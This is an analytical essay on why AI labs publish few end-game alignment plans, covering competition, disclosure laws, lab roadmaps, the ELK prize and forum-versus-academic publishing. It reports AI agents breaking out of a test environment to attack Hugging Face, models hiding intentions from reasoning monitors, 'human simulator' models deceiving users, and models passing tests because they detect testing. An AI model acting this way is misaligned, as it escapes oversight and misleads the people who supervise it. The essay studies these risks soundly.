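Labs A and B each gain more by continuing, whatever the other does, so both continue and get 5 each. They would get 7 each if both paused. If A promises unconditionally to pause, it could get the worst result, 1. If A instead promises to pause only when B does, it gets either 5 or 7, provided each lab can check what the other is doing.

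Competition is therefore a good explanation for why a lab won't promise to pause alone, but a weaker one for why it has no published plan, because it could publish a plan to pause only if its rivals do too.

A conditional promise is worth little if the company can quietly rewrite the conditions. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz expected the new policy to have some influence on Anthropic's behaviour, but objected that Anthropic can change it whenever it likes, so readers mostly have to trust the company. The policy had already reached version 3.4 by July 2026.

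Companies may also do things they would not have promised. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. That month it also promised to slow or stop work if continuing would pose an "unacceptable" risk, but it gave outsiders no way to tell when a risk becomes unacceptable. This vagueness makes the promise easy to keep, but it also means the promise wouldn't help much in a plan.

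### Critics mostly write about companies that publish

Google had also promised governments that it would publish information about the safety of its models. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, a document that describes a model's abilities and how the company tested it. A spokesperson said on 2 April that Google had tested the model before release and that more information was "forthcoming". A week later, Google had not published the card. OpenAI had also been weeks late with the equivalent document for Deep Research, its research tool.

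Journalists were right to press Google on this, but their story depended on Google's promise, and a company that promises nothing is a less interesting target. The writer who tracked OpenAI's compute pledge admitted in July 2025 that he rarely criticised xAI or Meta, because they did so little about safety that he had less to write about. He considered xAI's record worse than those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, though he criticised those three much more.

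Caution also limits what individual employees say in public. A safety researcher at Google DeepMind wrote on LessWrong that he expects a large company to let employees speak to journalists or appear on podcasts if it trusts them not to say anything that could become a damaging headline. He added that communications staff often require the right to edit a podcast. He thought an employee who made one remark about the danger of AI would probably lose permission to speak publicly, though he did not expect the company to fire them. Senior managers might also start to see safety researchers as troublemakers. He accepted these limits because he thought he could do more good by influencing decisions inside the company.

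Another alignment researcher replied that the limits mislead the public, because listeners who hear experts talk cheerfully about their research assume the experts have things under control. He wanted lab researchers who would prefer the world to stop building superintelligence to say so, even in passing. He thought someone at Anthropic had said such things and kept working there, so companies may differ in what they allow.

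A third participant, who had worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, remembered a "vague miasma of fear" about speaking in public. Looking back, he often couldn't identify anything concrete he should have feared. At OpenAI, he had been afraid of angering people enough to get fired, even when he hardly cared whether he stayed.

An end-game plan is a bigger problem for an AI company than a podcast is, because readers may take its author's estimate of the risk for the company's official view. Even a researcher with no reason to expect punishment for writing one might decide that a paper on monitoring is less trouble.

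### Google DeepMind's paper

Frontier labs publish a lot about safety, and the gaps in what they publish can help show whether secrecy or caution is the main obstacle to publishing more. Technical details should be missing if it is secrecy, and dates, thresholds and commitments if it is caution.

Google DeepMind's "An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" is technically detailed. One of its proposals is amplified oversight, in which AI systems help people judge work that they couldn't check alone. Like OpenAI's case for iteration, the paper assumes that capabilities will grow without large sudden jumps.

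The paper covers AI up to about the level of the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. An end-game plan for superintelligence would need at least one more stage. A company plan would also need to cover who decides whether a safety case is good enough, and what Google would do if it wasn't and a rival was about to release a similar system. Google's researchers could hardly answer those questions for its executives.

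### Anthropic's roadmap

Anthropic comes closer to publishing commitments in its Frontier Safety Roadmap (2026), which sets public goals with dates for security, preventing misuse, alignment and policy. The company hopes that publishing these goals will act as a "forcing function" that makes departments coordinate on work they might otherwise put off, and that other developers will publish their own. Anthropic treats the pressure of a public promise as a benefit, which is almost the opposite of commercial caution.

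The roadmap's change log lists several revisions. In May 2026, for example, Anthropic postponed part of a project on extreme security measures from 15 May to 30 September to free staff and resources for more urgent security work. It reported in October that it had broadly achieved the project's aims. Anthropic says that the roadmap's goals may change, but that it will try not to make them less ambitious merely because it failed to carry them out.

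Anthropic retired its only alignment goal on 19 October 2026 without replacing it. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) preserves the original text. The company had planned to check a representative sample of its training data against Claude's Constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave. It also planned to examine each important model's behaviour and inner workings, and to test those examinations on models it had deliberately made misaligned.

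Anthropic reported that it had done much of this, but had tested its alignment arguments less thoroughly than it intended. It stopped running the check on training data routinely because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed. It is now considering which goals would be most effective for alignment. The obstacle seems to be difficulty more than caution, because the company openly described where it fell short and seems unsure what to aim for next.

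In the same roadmap, Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. By then, it expects to have tighter monitoring of its own AI development and regular alignment audits. An audit can show that a model is misaligned, but a plan would also have to cover how to fix the model, when to give up on it, and what evidence would justify letting it design its successor.

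### OpenAI's guidelines for training

OpenAI published its most detailed recent document, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, in September 2026. It followed an accident in July, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *Towards safety cases* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. Ideally, the documentation would be a full safety case, but OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" and said it could not yet produce one to the standards of aviation or nuclear power.

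The guidelines make specific recommendations about training. Developers should clean up tasks that would reward a model for cheating, track whether models realise they are being tested, and keep tamper-proof records of what their agents do. Automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, because the model might learn to hide its intentions from monitors that read that reasoning. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines do not cover how a company uses the finished model, internally or externally.

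According to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese technology site DoNews, OpenAI proposes that several senior managers should review the safety case for a training run and that each should be able to veto the run. Their performance reviews should take the safety case and any incident into account. If nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time, the run should pause automatically.

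By November, OpenAI had put some of this into practice. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. The company had also begun to train its frontier models without live access to the internet.

These measures could make a training run considerably safer, but they don't show how a lab should judge a system whose work its managers can't understand. OpenAI was willing to publish a lot of technical detail, so secrecy can't fully explain the gap. Commercial caution had perhaps become less of an obstacle too, since the attack on Hugging Face was already public and OpenAI had little left to lose by admitting that its safeguards had failed. OpenAI also learned from the incident, so the timing fits about equally well with the explanation that the problem is hard.

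### Limits that apply to every lab

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a way to make caution less of a competitive disadvantage. *People must remain in control of the future*, by its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far superintelligence can exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before crossing each threshold in a series. The first threshold would depend on whether they could reliably monitor the model.

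Altman and Brockman wrote that they increasingly had to make safety decisions without knowing whether other labs followed similar standards, and that the September pause came at "a real competitive cost". Shared standards would protect the more careful labs, much as a mutual pause does in the game above.

They suggested tracking progress partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. It is roughly one divided by the average probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next, so better models have lower scores. If that probability is typically one in ten, the perplexity is 10. OpenAI decided to publish its perplexity scores over time even though it considers them competitively sensitive.

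Secrecy can therefore weaken a plan's central rule, because a threshold is not much use to outsiders who can't see how close a lab is to it. OpenAI's decision also suggests that a company can disclose such a secret when it wants something in return, in this case a standard that would bind its rivals.

Proposals of this kind still leave the hardest details open. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) connects the idea to an essay published eight days earlier by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who wanted developers to agree on the improvements in monitoring that each threshold requires. The November proposal included neither perplexity limits nor a required level of monitoring. Altman called it "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).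 Nobody may know the right numbers yet, but OpenAI could have published a provisional one and explained how it would revise it, giving other labs something definite to accept or reject.

Mowshowitz had raised a related problem with OpenAI's earlier safety philosophy. He expected competitors and customers to put enormous pressure on the company to remove people from decisions once they stopped adding anything useful, and he asked, "What's the plan?" A limit on capabilities answers part of that question if other developers accept it.

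### Disclosure laws

Governments can make companies publish more whether or not their rivals do. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. It also bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about those risks. Each violation of the law can bring a penalty of up to $1 million. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027.

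These laws weaken one reason for silence. If every large developer has to publish a framework, a company can no longer avoid criticism by not having one, and journalists can compare several frameworks instead of attacking the only one they can find. Anthropic supports wider duties of this kind. Its Advanced AI Framework of June 2026 asks governments to require frontier developers to test their most capable models, work with outside evaluators and disclose the results (Anthropic, 2026).

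The laws can also make companies more careful about what they write. A company that falls short of a vague aspiration in a blog post mostly risks embarrassment, but the state can fine it for breaking a precise commitment in its legal framework. Its lawyers will probably want that framework to contain little beyond what the law requires.

In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026) to show how it meets SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It kept its older Preparedness Framework as a separate document, which also covers practices that go beyond current legal requirements. TensorFeed, a technology site, described the new framework as the subset that the law can hold OpenAI to. OpenAI may have separated the documents simply because regulators in two places want specific information in a specific form. But the separation also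 lets it change its more ambitious policies without changing its legal commitments.

The new framework mostly applies to models OpenAI has already released, but it also covers some internal models because of the risk that they could get around human oversight. SB 53 doesn't require developers to explain how they intend to make superintelligence trustworthy, so a company can comply fully without an end-game plan.

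A company that voluntarily published an end-game alignment plan would take on some legal risk, though perhaps not much. SB 53 excuses statements that a developer makes in good faith if they were reasonable in the circumstances. A plan that states its assumptions and admits its uncertainty should be easier to defend than a confident claim that everything is under control, but a cautious lawyer might still advise against publishing it.

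### Leaving out the sensitive parts

SB 53 lets companies redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish, as long as they describe in general terms what they removed and why. Anthropic similarly redacts the public version of its roadmap to protect intellectual property and avoid helping attackers. It shares the full text with all its full-time employees, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board.

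Secrecy is therefore a poor reason to publish no plan at all, because a lab can leave out the sensitive details. It could omit the design of its monitors and still explain what they have to catch, which team can stop a training run, and what happens if the monitors fail. Some plans might depend so heavily on one secret method that readers couldn't judge them without it, but the lab could at least say that the plan assumes the method works.

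Redaction does much less to overcome commercial caution. If Anthropic blacked out the deadlines in its roadmap, it would avoid the embarrassment of missing them, but it would also lose the pressure to meet them.

Confidential review by outsiders might help more. In 2026, Anthropic committed to embedding independent evaluators with deeper access to its models and internal information, and set a 15 December deadline for publishing a proposal on how governments could support such work. Evaluators with that access could confirm that a company has a plan and is following it, even if the company keeps the plan private. But other labs and outside researchers still could not learn from the plan or look for steps that might fail.

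## Why conceptual work is hard to judge and to reward

An outside evaluator who reads a lab's private plan can check fairly easily whether the lab is following it, but judging whether the plan is good is much harder. It is just as hard for funders, managers and hiring committees, who can only reward people for good plans if they can tell those plans apart from bad ones.

Work is legible if outsiders such as reviewers, funders or managers can easily judge it. Conceptual alignment work, which produces arguments, definitions or problem statements rather than experiments or code, tends to be illegible, and end-game plans are mostly work of this kind.

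Work is legible when other people can check it, which is separate from whether it is clear, correct or popular. Anyone can understand the sentence "the first AI that matches a top alignment researcher will probably not be scheming", but nobody knows how to check it. A badly written paper can be legible if readers can run its code. A funder can spot a mistake in a sum at once, while a correct argument about superintelligence may stay illegible for years. A test result that makes a fashionable method look bad will annoy the method's supporters, but it is very legible because they can all rerun the test.

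It helps to ask separately whether a piece of work is correct and whether it matters. Here are three examples:

| Work | Can an outsider check that it is correct? | Can an outsider check that it helps make superintelligence safe? |
|---|---|---|
| A benchmark result showing that a new training method halves how often a model lies | Yes, by rerunning the test | Not directly, because a smarter model may behave differently |
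| A proof about how an ideal reasoner should bet on unproven mathematical statements | Yes, with a mathematician's help | No, because real AI systems may not resemble the ideal reasoner |
| A ten-step end-game plan | Only in parts | No |

A reviewer can confirm that a benchmark result or a proof was difficult to produce and is correct, but not that it is important. The reviewer can leave that question to others, and difficult, correct work is often enough for a career. A researcher who writes a plan can't rely on difficulty and correctness in the same way, because a plan is supposed to be useful and has little else to recommend it.

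### The evaluator's problem

A manager who doubts an experiment can ask someone to repeat it, but checking a plan as broad as Hobbhahn's would require a close reading by experts in several fields, most of whom are busy with their own research. The organisers of the AI Alignment Prize, a contest for alignment work that ran from 2017 to 2019, found that their own time was one of the main limits on the contest.

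Experts can also read the same plan carefully and reach opposite verdicts because they started from different premises. Someone who expects AI to improve gradually, as OpenAI does, will probably accept a step that relies on lessons from the previous model. Someone who expects a sharp left turn, as Soares does, will reject it, and neither can point to an error the other has made. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith notes in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) that people disagree even about which existing alignment research is good. Anyone who wants research "at the level of top human experts" therefore has to specify which experts they mean.

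Unreliable judgement makes plans a poor investment even for a funder who badly wants good ones. Suppose one in ten plans and one in ten proposed experiments are good, and reviewers judge 95% of the experiments correctly but only 65% of the plans. A favourable review then raises an experiment's chance of being good from 10% to 68%, but a plan's only from 10% to 17%. If the funder pays for every plan that gets a favourable review, about five in six of those grants go to bad plans. A second favourable review would raise a plan's chance of being good to 28% if the two reviewers made mistakes independently, and to less if they shared premises.

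### Wei Dai's argument

Wei Dai is a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography and, according to Forethought, a research organisation that interviewed him in 2026, for long-standing contributions to AI safety. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), Dai applied the idea of legibility to problems instead of work, and to company leaders and policymakers instead of funders. He argued roughly as follows:

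1. Leaders are unlikely to deploy an AI, or let others deploy it, while a safety problem they understand looks unsolved.
2. They may well deploy it despite an unsolved problem that they don't understand.
3. Researchers who solve a legible problem therefore bring deployment closer, which leaves less time for the illegible problems.
4. Problems that are illegible to leaders are often illegible to researchers and funders too, so few people work on them.

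Dai concluded that work on very legible problems does little to prevent a catastrophe and may make one more likely. He thought the most important work was making illegible problems legible, which he considered almost as good as solving them.

Suppose a lab's leaders understand three of five serious problems and will deploy their AI once those three look solved. If researchers solve the last of the three in 2028 instead of 2030, anyone working on the other two has two fewer years before deployment.

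Dai's example of a legible problem was a model that helps terrorists build biological weapons. At first he gave no example of an illegible one, because he expected most readers to misunderstand it or dismiss it as not real. After many requests he published a list, which included the risk that advanced AI will make catastrophic errors in philosophy.

Commenters most often objected to the first premise. Several doubted that leaders wait for even obvious problems to be solved, and one pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after its Grok chatbot's "MechaHitler" incident. Dai replied that his argument could be restated to cover only the problems that delay deployment. The restated argument remains valid but applies to much less research. OpenAI's pause in September 2026 suggests that some problems can stop a lab, at least for a while.

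Another reader was suspicious of any argument that people should avoid a straightforward improvement because others will respond to it badly. Dai answered that the usual case against making AI more capable is the same kind of argument, since a capable AI does harm only if somebody deploys it too early or fails to secure it. The reader thought that case depended less on other people's mistakes, because capabilities researchers are directly building something dangerous. The reader worried instead that legible work often makes the illegible problems worse.

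Dai himself raised the objection, which he attributed to Paul Christiano, that researchers sometimes have to solve a legible problem to learn how to solve a less legible one. A commenter added that problems tend to become legible when researchers can test them, which is also when research on them is most productive. The commenter also doubted that the third premise held in the case that had prompted Dai's post, the news that Carlsmith was joining Anthropic. The commenter expected Carlsmith to work on the document that describes how Anthropic's models should behave, and argued that improving it wouldn't speed anything up because Anthropic was very unlikely to delay a model over a mediocre document.

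Dai's argument gives a reason to value end-game plans, because an author who tries to list every necessary step may find problems that nobody else has noticed. One commenter was already writing an essay arguing that research on planning is currently the most valuable kind, since people agree so little about what else to work on. But Dai's reasoning also applies to incomplete plans. If a plan convincingly deals with every problem that a lab's leaders understand, they may take it as permission to go ahead.

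### The prize for Eliciting Latent Knowledge

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) made the conceptual problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) much easier to judge by turning it into a contest. ELK means getting an AI to report what it knows.

Suppose an AI watches a museum through security cameras and predicts what the video will show next. A thief steals a painting and feeds the camera a fake image of it. The AI's internal calculations represent the theft, but the video looks normal. A guard asks the AI whether the painting is still there.

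The developers had trained the AI to answer such questions by rewarding answers that people judged correct. It could have earned those rewards either by reporting what it knew or by working out what a person watching the video would believe and reporting that. ARC calls an AI that does the second a "human simulator". In the museum, a human simulator tells the guard that the painting is safe. In the blog post *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, someone asks such a model whether it is completely honest, and it answers yes because that is what the person is most likely to believe.

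In the contest announced in the Alignment Research Center's (ARC) *Prizes for ELK proposals* (2022), contestants had to describe a way of training an AI to report what it knows. ARC then looked for a counterexample, meaning a possible world in which an AI trained that way would give a clearly wrong answer to a simple question despite knowing better. One counterexample defeated a proposal, even if it might never come up in practice. By the time ARC announced the contest, it had found a counterexample to every strategy it had thought of.

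ARC also paid for proposals that it could defeat. A proposal could win $5,000 if it handled all the published counterexamples, so that ARC needed a new one to break it. ARC offered $50,000 for a proposal it hadn't considered that either looked promising enough or took a new idea to break. When ARC published another counterexample in the comments, later entries had to handle it too. Contestants could also email a rough outline to find out whether they were on the right track.

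The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals in its ELK contest. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won $50,000. ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that Holden Karnofsky would have won $15,000 if he hadn't been on ARC's board. He estimated he had spent 20 to 30 hours on his proposals, and he didn't think they were substantial progress on alignment.

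The counterexample rule made disagreements easier to settle, because two people who disagree about whether an idea is promising can still agree that it fails in a world one of them has described in detail.

ARC's staff still had to understand each proposal and judge how promising it was, and they warned contestants that the rules "aren't fully precise". The contest also couldn't settle whether ELK was the right problem. Someone who thinks the worst cases will never happen could agree with all of ARC's verdicts and still see no reason to care about them.

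### Could counterexamples judge a whole plan?

To judge end-game plans by ARC's rule, a funder would first need an agreed definition of failure. In the ELK contest, a proposal failed if the AI gave a clearly wrong answer to a simple question. But people disagree about what failure would mean for an end-game plan, for instance whether it would include a trustworthy superintelligence controlled by a dictator.

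The funder would also have to decide which possible worlds count as counterexamples. ARC could allow very unlikely ones because it was looking for a training method that works even in the worst case. But no plan works in every possible world, since a critic can always imagine a rival lab releasing a dangerous superintelligence tomorrow. The funder could accept only counterexamples with at least a 5% chance of happening, but then the experts would have to agree on probabilities, and many of their disputes about plans are disputes about probabilities.

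ARC's rule would work better for a plan's technical steps, such as a method of detecting scheming. But even if every step survived, someone would have to judge whether the steps were enough together. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute describe a similar difficulty with safety assessments in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026). They warn that a lab can combine correct pieces of research into a badly wrong estimate of the risk, because the pieces share assumptions and methods.

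For example, suppose a lab thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. The model then passes three tests, each of which a safe model is ten times more likely to pass. If the tests are independent, the odds that the model is safe rise to 1,000 to 1, so the risk that it is unsafe is about 0.1%. But if an unsafe model that passes one test always passes the other two, perhaps because it can tell when people are testing it, the odds rise only to 10 to 1 and the risk is about 9%. A lab that wrongly assumed the tests were independent would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 90, even though each test was accurate.

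A funder could still borrow the more modest half of ARC's rule by publishing a list of known ways plans fail, such as relying on two safeguards that a model can beat with the same trick, and paying for any plan that deals with all of them. Although the payment wouldn't certify that a plan works, authors would know how to earn it, and critics could add new flaws to the list.

### Research that AI can score

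Frontier labs hope to hand much of their alignment research to AI, so they need to judge a large amount of AI-produced work. OpenAI's 2022 plan assumed that checking alignment research is much easier than doing it. Carlsmith argues that how much easier checking is depends on the kind of research.

Research is easiest to evaluate when it aims to improve a number, such as a model's score on a test. Evaluating what Carlsmith calls normal science, which includes physics and biology, takes more judgement, but evaluators can rely on experiments and mathematics. He calls research conceptual if evaluators mostly have to think and argue about it, as in philosophy or predictions about the distant future. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough but isn't conceptual research in this sense, because other physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions. Carlsmith's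 examples of conceptual alignment research include overall strategies, ARC's work on ELK, and Google DeepMind's paper on its approach to AGI safety.

Developers can use good evaluations to train an AI to do conceptual work and to tell whether a change has improved the results. If they evaluate the work badly, they may train the AI to flatter their biases, or may not know what to make of its output. Bowkis and colleagues expect training to remove the mistakes that reviewers notice and leave the ones they are least likely to notice. They compare people who supervise such AI systems to a funding body that evaluates the results of a grant.

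Evaluators who can't judge a piece of work directly can look at how it was produced. Carlsmith's example is a string theory textbook, which a reader could assess by following the physics or by checking the authors' reputations and the peer review. The second method is reasonable, but if a funder judges plans by their authors' records, a newcomer with an excellent plan has little chance of funding.

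Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that labs can automate the experimental part of alignment research first and use it to evaluate the rest better. For instance, researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether AI assistance helps people find them. One of his readers was uneasy about this, because an AI that produces insights people can check may still be missing many others. Carlsmith also grants that conceptual research may be no harder to automate than experimental research, since current models already seem decent at philosophy.

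In August 2026, researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme tested automation on the measurable part of alignment. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covers ten failures, including deception, flattery, power seeking and leaks of private information. For each, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier research, invented training methods and tried them on a small model for up to 48 hours.

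Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect result. If the untrained model scored 40% on a test and the trained model scored 70%, the method closed half the gap. They combined the scores from three to five tests per failure with a geometric mean, so a method that made no progress on one test scored zero overall. They rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

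Claude found methods that worked for all ten failures. The top methods also improved results on tests Claude had never seen, and the methods that Chen and colleagues tried on larger models still worked there. Twenty-eight safety researchers spent up to eight hours each and contributed 30 ideas on seven of the failures, but Claude's best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Starting Claude from a human idea made no clear difference.

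The comparison with human researchers is weaker than it sounds. The researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, whereas Claude's result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, and picking the best favours lucky scores. Anthropic reports that on deception Claude closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while six researchers averaged 20%. But this compares the best result from each run with the average human proposal, and Claude's best method was only 20% better than the best human one.

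The scoring also missed some damage to general abilities. On the test of following instructions, the check could reliably detect only large drops, of around 11 to 13 percentage points. The chosen methods lowered results on that test for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases, but still passed the check.

More importantly for plans, Claude could work only on failures that people already knew how to measure. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some failures have no benchmark because they are new or rare, and that they didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training. They contrast their ten failures with harder problems such as ELK. Nobody scored Claude on three questions that an end-game plan has to answer: whether these were the right ten failures, what a lab should do about a failure it can't measure, and when the results would justify building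 a more capable model.

Chen and colleagues suggest that people should choose or build the benchmarks while AI looks for methods that improve the scores. Claude cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher. If research that is easy to judge becomes that cheap, labs could afford to move people to planning. They could also spend the savings on more of the same research, since managers can see what the money bought.

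### Is illegible work unrewarded because it is poor?

A less sympathetic explanation for why conceptual work is rewarded so little is that most of it isn't good. One of Dai's commenters supported publishing lists of neglected problems but suspected that many entries would be "neglected for good reason". Another, who was giving up income to work on illegible problems, asked how anyone could tell who was making progress on them and who was wasting their time.

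It is reasonable to suspect that conceptual work may be worse on average, even if the researchers are just as able, because they have no experiments to correct their mistakes. For much of the 19th century, physicists believed that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether, and they gave up the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905. Bowkis and colleagues use this example to show how badly experts can judge an idea before evidence changes their minds.

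Some conceptual work has turned out well. Carlsmith points out that researchers can now test several once purely theoretical ideas about deceptive AI and about using AI to help people supervise AI. But these are the ideas people remember, and nobody has counted the ones that led nowhere.

Poor quality and poor rewards can also cause each other. Suppose good plans are worth 100 units to a funder and bad ones nothing, and the funder can't tell them apart. If one plan in ten is good, the funder will pay at most 10 for any plan. An author who could write a good plan but can earn 20 from experiments will choose the experiments. As such authors leave, the share of good plans falls and the funder will pay even less. An outsider who saw only the poor plans that remained would be wrong to infer that nobody could have written better ones. In Wentworth's selection model, by contrast, people leave because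 they are stuck.

Contests give a little evidence about what happens when someone rewards conceptual work. ARC awarded roughly one prize for every six proposals, so a fair number of people could contribute once they knew what counted as a contribution. The unclaimed $50,000 is more consistent with the problem being hard.

The AI Alignment Prize also seems to have changed what at least one researcher published. The researcher, who won a prize, was usually reluctant to publish anything without non-trivial theorems, partly for subjective reasons, but thought an essay on a research agenda would suit the contest. Without the prize, they would probably have written it much later or not at all.

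## Forums and academic venues: two audiences with different standards

A researcher who has written an essay without theorems or experiments could post it on LessWrong the same day. A conference or journal would take months and might reject it, but an acceptance would help her get a university job. An end-game plan is much easier to publish on a forum, so the people who judge academic careers may never see it.

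### What each format requires and rewards

| | Forum post | Conference paper |
|---|---|---|
| Length | As long as the author likes | A page limit on the main text, with details in appendices |
| Citations | Links to whatever the author found useful | An account of earlier and rival work |
| Evidence | Arguments and rough estimates are enough | Usually experiments or proofs, except in position-paper tracks |
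| Tone | Casual, and authors often admit what they left out | Formal, and authors present a finished piece of work |
| Speed | Minutes | Three months or more |
| Correcting errors | Readers comment in public and the author edits the post | Reviewers object in advance, and later corrections often take another paper |
| Value for a job | Helps with employers and funders who read the forum | Helps almost anywhere that hires researchers |

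Speed matters a lot to people who expect AGI soon. Hobbhahn complains in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier is "like three years in the rest of the world". Jacob Hilton, who runs ARC, says in the same article that someone who expects AGI to take off within two years may feel there is no time to stand around writing. That feeling would discourage researchers from writing long plans as well as papers.

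Forum authors can also publish work that they know is incomplete. Arb Research's 2025 review of technical AI safety, posted on LessWrong, has around 800 links, and its authors spent only about two hours on each entry. They asked readers to point out mistakes and promised to correct them. A conference reviewer would be unlikely to accept a paper on those terms, but this approach gave readers an overview of the field quickly.

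This kind of correction works only if knowledgeable people read the post. *An Alignment Journal*, written by the founders of a new alignment journal, says that a few online papers get deep scrutiny, but expert review is often missing for all but the most popular work. A fifty-page plan by an unknown author could easily get no serious criticism.

### Why a plan suits a forum

Hobbhahn could post his plan and say it was a sketch, whereas a conference reviewer would probably have told him to finish it first. On a forum, a security expert can comment on the security section and ignore the rest, while a conference needs a few reviewers who will judge the whole paper. If a lab changes its policy a month later, the author can update the affected step in the forum post.

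Most forum readers already know what scheming is, and many think superintelligence could arrive soon. An author writing for machine-learning researchers in general would have to explain and defend these ideas before presenting the plan. But skipping those explanations on LessWrong makes a post harder for outsiders to follow, and outsiders are the most likely to question an assumption that all the regular readers share.

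### What the author gives up

In *Publish or perish* (2023), David Krueger, an AI professor, described urging alignment researchers outside academia to publish in machine-learning venues. They answered that they could already talk to everyone they wanted to, didn't know how to write such papers, and were too busy to learn. Krueger concluded that this was an incentive problem and that funders should perhaps pay only people who produce legible work.

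Krueger also offered a more cynical explanation. Researchers who don't publish properly create a "moat" around their work, because newcomers have to talk to them and more skilled competitors are less likely to make the work obsolete. He stressed that he wasn't accusing anyone of bad motives.

One reader found the moat theory implausible, since anyone can follow a link to the Alignment Forum, while many journals charge for access. Another thought forum authors were less protected than academics, because an academic could take an idea from LessWrong and get the credit. This reader's simpler explanation was that formatting research for academia is boring and people exaggerate how long it takes.

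The best defence of skipping academic publication came from an alignment researcher who draws on neuroscience. He had published no peer-reviewed papers on alignment in two years of full-time work. He guessed that getting results into a machine-learning conference would at least halve the research some people do. He was confident that he had reached more neuroscientists informally than he would have through journals. Some researchers had told him that he might be the first person, apart from referees and close collaborators, to read their peer-reviewed papers in detail.

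Someone pointed out in reply that he was unusually good at contacting people and already had a PhD. Newcomers need a record that is easier for others to assess if they are to be taken seriously, so they give up more by posting a plan on a forum.

If funders followed Krueger's suggestion, they might get more papers and fewer plans, because so much of a plan doesn't fit into a paper.

### Moving posts to arXiv

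In 2022, a contributor to the Alignment Forum proposed a compromise in which many forum posts would also go on arXiv. This would take little extra work, perhaps less than an hour if a post already looked like a paper. More people would read and cite the posts, and the author might get useful feedback from outside the alignment community.

One reader had written a technical analysis of grokking, in which a neural network first memorises its training examples and only much later learns the general rule. He submitted the post as a printed PDF, and arXiv rejected it as a blog post. It then rejected a properly formatted version too. Another author paid someone to convert a long series about the safety of brain-like AI for arXiv, which also rejected it.

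Other conversions succeeded. A paper classifying the ways a measure can fail once people aim for it began as a forum post and received more than fifty citations. But converting a post can take much longer than writing it. The author of another post guessed that it had taken less than 20 hours to write, not counting the reading and thinking behind it, while turning it into a paper took the author and a colleague between 110 and 150 hours. They thought that the added text, figures and citations improved the work, but that the more scholarly style did not.

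A plan is longer than most posts and harder to support with citations, so it would probably take even longer. Since October 2025, arXiv's rule on position papers has added the risk that an author does all this work and still can't post the result there.

### How the split could discourage plans

Suppose a computer scientist at a university would be good at writing end-game plans. She follows conference papers, which rarely cite forum posts, so she doesn't know which plans exist or where they fail. A doctoral student who reads LessWrong every day knows all the plans, but he wants a university job and a forum post won't help him get one, so he writes papers instead. Academics don't see plans, so they give no credit for them, and few academics write plans without credit.

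This is a plausible account of why universities produce so few plans, but it is much less convincing for the many forum authors who have no interest in a university job. Their employers and funders often read these forums, so a good plan would impress them. Yet plans are scarce on LessWrong too, even though posting one there is free and needs no approval. For these authors, some other obstacle must matter more, such as the difficulty of writing a plan that works.

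Academics may also be easier to reach than the argument assumes. One of Krueger's critics pointed out that academics do read blog posts, and that machine-learning researchers often write them to accompany their papers. Transformer reports that academic interest in safety has grown quickly, with applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, rising about twentyfold in three years.

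### How separate are the communities?

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied how the AI safety community produces knowledge and recruits people. They argued that its web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize contests reinforce each other. For example, a student might find the forums through a university club, choose a job because of what she reads there, and keep using them to follow research on making language models safer.

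If Ahmed and colleagues are right, forum authors do have career incentives, but these come from within the community. They did not examine other research communities in depth, so we can't tell from their study how unusual this is. When someone posted the paper's abstract and introduction on LessWrong, one reader disliked the large blocks of text and couldn't find the main takeaway, which shows how the standards differ.

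Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured a different divide, between AI safety and AI ethics, which mostly studies present harms such as biased decisions. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers about safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. About 45% contained only safety keywords, 46% contained only ethics keywords, and the rest contained both.

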